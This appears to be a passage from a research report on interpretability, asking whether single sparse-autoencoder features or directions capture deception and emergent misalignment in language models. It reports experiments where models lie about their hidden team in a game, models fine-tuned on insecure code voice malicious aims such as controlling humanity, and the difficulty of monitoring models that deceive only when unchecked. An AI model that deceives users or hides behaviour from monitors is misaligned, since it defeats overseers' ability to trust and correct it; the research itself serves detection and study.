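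The same mismatch is common in research on language models. "Deception" can mean anything from a denial to a deliberately bad chess move, while a sparse autoencoder may divide a model's activity into millions of features, so almost any broad behavior will seem to have many mechanisms. A researcher can describe both behavior and mechanism at the same level of detail by narrowing the behavior, perhaps to "denying a fact stated in the prompt", or by treating a group of features as one mechanism.

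But a researcher can easily find a match between a behavior and a mechanism by adjusting the level of detail. At the coarsest level, the whole network is the one mechanism for everything it does. The chosen level is therefore justified only if it helps predict something, such as the effect of an ablation. A mismatch in level of detail also doesn't explain every result. The researchers used the same level for Gemma and Llama, but the models differed in how well one steering vector worked for sycophancy about both facts and opinions.

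In 2000, Lawrence Shapiro asked which differences between realizers should count. Steel and aluminum corkscrews remove corks in the same way, so he would not count them as different realizers. Features for different names in a language model may also differ only in ways that don't affect how they work. Shapiro also thought that realizers that do work differently would have little in common beyond what their name already implies, such as the fact that all mousetraps can catch mice.

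### Intentions and algorithms

Even if deception had only one mechanism, a single feature might not represent it. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, a 2025 forum post, distinguishes intentional from algorithmic descriptions of a model. An intentional description attributes beliefs, desires or plans to the model, as in "the model wants to hide the tip from its boss". An algorithmic description states how the model computes its output. Strategic deception is part of the intentional description, while features and circuits are part of the algorithmic one.

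The post uses "simple correspondence" for the most convenient case, in which one algorithmic variable matches one intentional state. Its example is the refusal direction, assuming that reading it would reveal whether the model had decided to refuse. Later work on refusal shows that even this example is less simple than it looked.

The post lists several other possibilities. An intentional state might consist of simpler intentional states, which consist of still simpler ones, until at some level each has its own variable. The same state might also have redundant or overlapping representations. For instance, a model could store a fact in three slightly different ways and use a different algorithm depending on how the user phrases the question, which this report would call degeneracy.

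The hardest possibility is that the state has no variable of its own at any level. A chess program may "know" that one move is better than another only in the sense that its search through possible games leads it to choose that move. No single part of the algorithm contains this knowledge. The post borrows the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the university is. The university is the way those parts are organized. Looking for a deception feature could be the same kind of mistake.

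The post leaves open which of these possibilities is true of language models. It recommends studying the abilities that strategic deception seems to require: a model of the world, a model of oneself, a model of what the user thinks, the pursuit of long-term goals and the ability to reason without showing it. Some of these may have simple correspondences even if deception does not. But most of them are also useful for honest work. A good tutor, for example, needs to know what a student believes. Monitoring any one of these abilities would therefore raise many false alarms, so a monitor for deception would have to look for a combination of them.

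### A test of features labeled "deception"

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested whether features labeled as related to deception are active when models lie. They adapted a party game in which most players belong to one team and a hidden leader belongs to the other. The model receives an invented record of five rounds, is told that it is the hidden leader, and has to give a speech in the sixth. The other players ask it directly which team it is on. If it tells the truth, it will probably lose. All 38 models in the main version lied at least once, although each was tested between 2 and 30 times.

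The researchers then examined Gemma models using a public set of automatically labeled sparse autoencoder features. Features labeled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy was reliably active. The results were similar for examples from the insider trading scenario.

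Researchers steered Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 features related to deception and similar topics. Neither the lowest nor the highest setting of features such as "tactical deception and misdirection methods" stopped the model from lying about its team. By contrast, turning down a feature for bananas stopped it from mentioning bananas.

The paper's main text reports that turning down the deception features never produced an honest answer, but its appendix lists some exceptions to the general failure of steering. Turning three features all the way down together occasionally prevented lying, but it also made the text much less coherent. Turning up a feature labeled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" led to guilty confessions that read like public apologies. Turning up "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise did not.

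The inactive features are evidence against the first claim, that a feature with such a label is active whenever the model deceives. One reason may be that the labels describe topics. A feature that is active on stories about betrayal need not be active when a model lies, just as a person can lie without thinking about the concept of lying. The last exception supports the third claim for one feature, which could cause lying. But turning down other deception features did not stop the lies, so none of those was the only cause.

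The steering results fit degeneracy, because the model may have another way to lie when one feature is unavailable. They would also fit if the features had never contributed to the lies. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers would need to find which features were active during the lies in Llama, then ablate those features separately and together. The prompt also tells the model to play "ruthlessly to win", and hiding one's team is part of the game, so a feature for malicious deception could be inactive during these lies.

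DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success with features they did not choose by label. Across 149 insider trading prompts, overall feature activity differed between cases where Llama made the illegal trade and cases where it refused. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the features that differed most had labels such as "Securities market regulation" and "Quantity fields in structured data". But trading on a tip is not the same as lying about it, and activity would be expected to differ between a reply that places an order and one that declines to. The result shows that feature activity contains information about what the model did, but detecting deception would require more than that.

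### A persona behind broad misalignment

The strongest case for single features comes from a different kind of bad behavior. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained it a little further, on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Other narrow datasets, such as bad medical advice, also produce this effect, which is called emergent misalignment. The behavior ranges from recommending crimes to expressing a desire to control humanity, so a single feature that controlled all of it would support a very broad label.

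Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a feature that comes close to standing for a whole category of behavior. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad data. They picked out 1,000 features that had become more active on 44 test prompts, steered with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona", was active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

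The change in this feature's activity also separated all misaligned models in the study from all aligned ones. The feature's activity rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although misalignment did not appear in tests until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

This is good evidence that the feature can cause misalignment and that it is more active in models that have become misaligned. But the comparison between models averaged the feature's activity over many prompts, so the feature might still be inactive in some misaligned replies. It is also active on a villain's lines in ordinary text, so it is not specific to misaligned behavior.

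The toxic persona feature is also not the only cause of the bad behavior. The ten features had different effects. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not more factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire could produce factual errors. Each fine-tuned model had its own pattern of bad behavior, and no pattern matched the effect of any single feature. There may still be fewer than ten mechanisms, because the features' directions are more similar than expected by chance and the features may all feed into the same later step.

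Four studies from 2026 tested the idea in models with public weights:

- Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, steered four models with single features.
- Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for a small group of directions that distinguishes a reckless speaker from a careful one. He took it from a model that had not yet had any bad fine-tuning, by comparing its activity on identical text after two different descriptions of the speaker.
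- Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, and Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, computed single directions from misaligned models.

The table shows how their interventions changed the share of answers that another language model judged coherent and misaligned. The judges and questions differed, so the percentages are comparable only within a row.

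| Source | Model | Intervention | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetter and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B, aligned | Add one feature | About 0% | 62% |
| Vetter and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, misaligned | Subtract one feature | 17% to 28% | About 1% |
| Nadaf | Qwen2.5-14B, aligned | Add the persona directions | About 0% | 45.4% |
| Nadaf | Qwen2.5-14B, during bad fine-tuning | Remove the persona directions | 27.7% | 0.0% |
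| Drake and Eberstadt | Qwen2.5, misaligned | Ablate one direction | 21% | 10% |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Qwen2.5, during bad fine-tuning | Steer away from one direction | About 24% | About 50% |
| Li and colleagues | Olmo 3.1 32B, misaligned by medical advice | Ablate its own direction | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Li and colleagues | Olmo 3.1 32B, misaligned by medical advice | Ablate the direction from a model trained on insecure code | 4.5% | 15.3% |

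Adding one feature can be enough to cause misalignment. In Gemma 3, it produced more misalignment than any of the fine-tuning, which reached 35% at most. Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 random features per model, and these almost never caused coherent misalignment. But several features worked, and the three strongest in Gemma 2 led to distinct kinds of answer to the same question: one about being worshipped by the whole world, one about how men and women ought to behave, and one about mobilizing the masses.

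Subtracting the features that caused the most misalignment was not always the best way to remove it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the strongest feature did not consistently realign the fine-tuned models, although another feature worked in Gemma 2. A feature can therefore produce misalignment even if a fine-tuned model becomes misaligned through a different mechanism. The same problem arose with the sheaves in GPT-2 Small.

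In Nadaf's experiment, removing the persona directions cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random group of the same size changed nothing. Removing the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being fine-tuned on. The result looks like the best evidence that misalignment needs these directions, but broad misalignment may have disappeared because the model hadn't learned the bad advice it would have generalized from.

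When Drake and Eberstadt ablated one direction in a model that was already misaligned, about half the misalignment remained. Either the rest came from another mechanism or the direction captured only part of a single mechanism. More surprisingly, steering away from the direction during fine-tuning roughly doubled the misalignment, while steering along random directions did not increase it. They suggest that with openly harmful training data, the persona is only part of a more distributed solution. The model may instead have learned a stronger shift along the direction to offset the steering, and overshot once the steering stopped, which would require only one mechanism.

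The training method also affects how often a model gives misaligned answers. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, and 3.4% of its answers were misaligned when they adjusted a small add-on to the weights, compared with 0.3% when they adjusted all the weights on the same data.

Li and colleagues provide the clearest warning against a general "misalignment" label. Earlier work had found that models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice had very similar misalignment directions. Li and colleagues found the same for medical and financial advice in Olmo, where the directions had a cosine similarity of 0.77. But the similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Format seems to account for part of the difference. In Qwen, rewriting the medical advice as code without changing its content gave a direction with a similarity of only 0.46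 to the original. Ablating the code direction from the medical model more than tripled its misalignment, though it would help to know how much ablating a random direction changes misalignment.

Li and colleagues also question the word "persona", because the fine-tuned models behaved worse on prompts that resembled the fine-tuning data, while an evil character should show up on every topic. They measured resemblance using the activity of the original model. Across four models trained on insecure code, the average correlation between a prompt's distance from the fine-tuning data and misbehavior was −0.75. It was only −0.08 when the original models were just told to be evil. These findings compare separately fine-tuned models, so they do not show that any one model has several routes to misalignment.

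Some of the effects may also be less stable than they appear. Wang and colleagues found that 120 examples of secure code were enough to realign a misaligned GPT-4o. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly quick recovery in the models it tested, but attributes it largely to the length of the training responses. With length held constant, the models could become misaligned and realigned repeatedly. A sudden drop in misalignment therefore does not necessarily mean that a persona has gone.

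### Narrower labels

The simplest way to repair a label that covers too much is to split the category. "Deception" could become "denying a known fact", "misleading with a true statement" and so on, each with its own feature. In the invented example, three features that each catch 95% of one mechanism's cases would together catch at least 95% of the deception, whatever the mix of mechanisms. But using three features also produces more false alarms. If each feature is active in 5% of honest replies, independently of the others, at least one will be active in 14% of them. Keeping the total at 5% would require each feature to be active in only about 1.7% of honest replies.

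Narrower categories of behavior may still not match the mechanisms. Fine-tuned lie detectors, for instance, transferred according to surface similarity more than type of lie. It is also unclear how far to split the categories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same worry about Kim's approach, which could end with a separate category for each individual at each moment and leave no generalizations to make. It is reasonable to stop when further splitting no longer improves predictions about new inputs or interventions.

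Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the right way to divide a network depends on the researcher's goal, and that there may be no single correct division. They imagine three circuits that a developer might label "deceptive". One hides dangerous abilities from regulators, another withholds the home addresses of public figures, and a third withholds a diagnosis from a user who describes chest pain and sends them to emergency care. The developer would want to remove only the first, but the network need not contain a division that matches this ethical distinction. If all three circuits relied on the same part to withhold information, ablating that part would disable all of them.

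### Labels for particular contexts

Another remedy is to keep the feature but limit its label to a particular context. The philosopher David Lewis suggested something similar in reply to Putnam. The statements "the winning lottery number is 03" and "the winning lottery number is 61" are compatible if they refer to different weeks. In the same way, pain could be one state in humans and another in mollusks. For a language model, the label would be "in context *S*, the model is deceiving if and only if feature *F* is active".

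Such labels can make otherwise useless features useful. For example, the activity of the "Country Identification" parcel in Gemma could help distinguish true answers from false ones if the observer knew whether the model was answering trick questions or plain ones. A company that uses a model for one job could test a feature on that job alone. But a label helps only if people can recognize the context without already knowing whether the model is deceiving, and only in contexts that someone has tested.

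De Wit and Matheson think neuroscientists need to go further than what they call weak contextualism, the view that a brain part contributes to different behaviors but always performs the same computation. They hold a view called strong contextualism, in which the computation itself changes with the context. They compare a brain part to a piston in a truck, which normally helps drive the wheels but can also help slow the truck when the driver uses the engine brake. They add that no description, however abstract, is sure to cover every use of a part, because people keep acquiring new skills.

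The piston is an imperfect example because it compresses gas in both cases. The label "compresses gas" applies without context, though it doesn't show whether the truck is speeding up or slowing down. A general label could fail because new uses may appear, but not every general label will. Whether one holds for a feature in a language model has to be tested. If the feature's effect on later components stays the same across contexts, one description of its computation is enough, even if its effect on behavior varies.

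### Labels for a last step, or for behavior alone

If several mechanisms end in the same step, a researcher can label that step. This seems most promising for refusal, where different reasons for refusing may lead to the same late stage. A feature for that stage could detect a refusal whatever caused it, as long as it is labeled "producing a refusal" and not "recognizing harm". It would reveal little about why the model refused and would become active only after the model had settled on refusing.

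For deception, a last step is less useful. Lies and honest replies both end with writing a plausible sentence, so a feature for that step would be active all the time. A shared step in the middle would be more informative. The toxic persona may be one, since many kinds of bad training data raise its activity and many kinds of bad behavior follow. But the differences between medical advice and insecure code suggest that not all misalignment passes through the same step in every model.

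The remaining option is to keep the broad label but use it only for behavior. "Deception" would then describe how a model's replies affect readers, and researchers would make no claim about features. That is enough for comparing models, writing rules or measuring whether a change in training helped. The finding that 38 models lied when lying could win them a game is useful even though nobody knows whether they did so through the same mechanism. But a behavioral label cannot help detect a model that deceives only when nobody is checking, and detecting such models is one of the main reasons to look for features.
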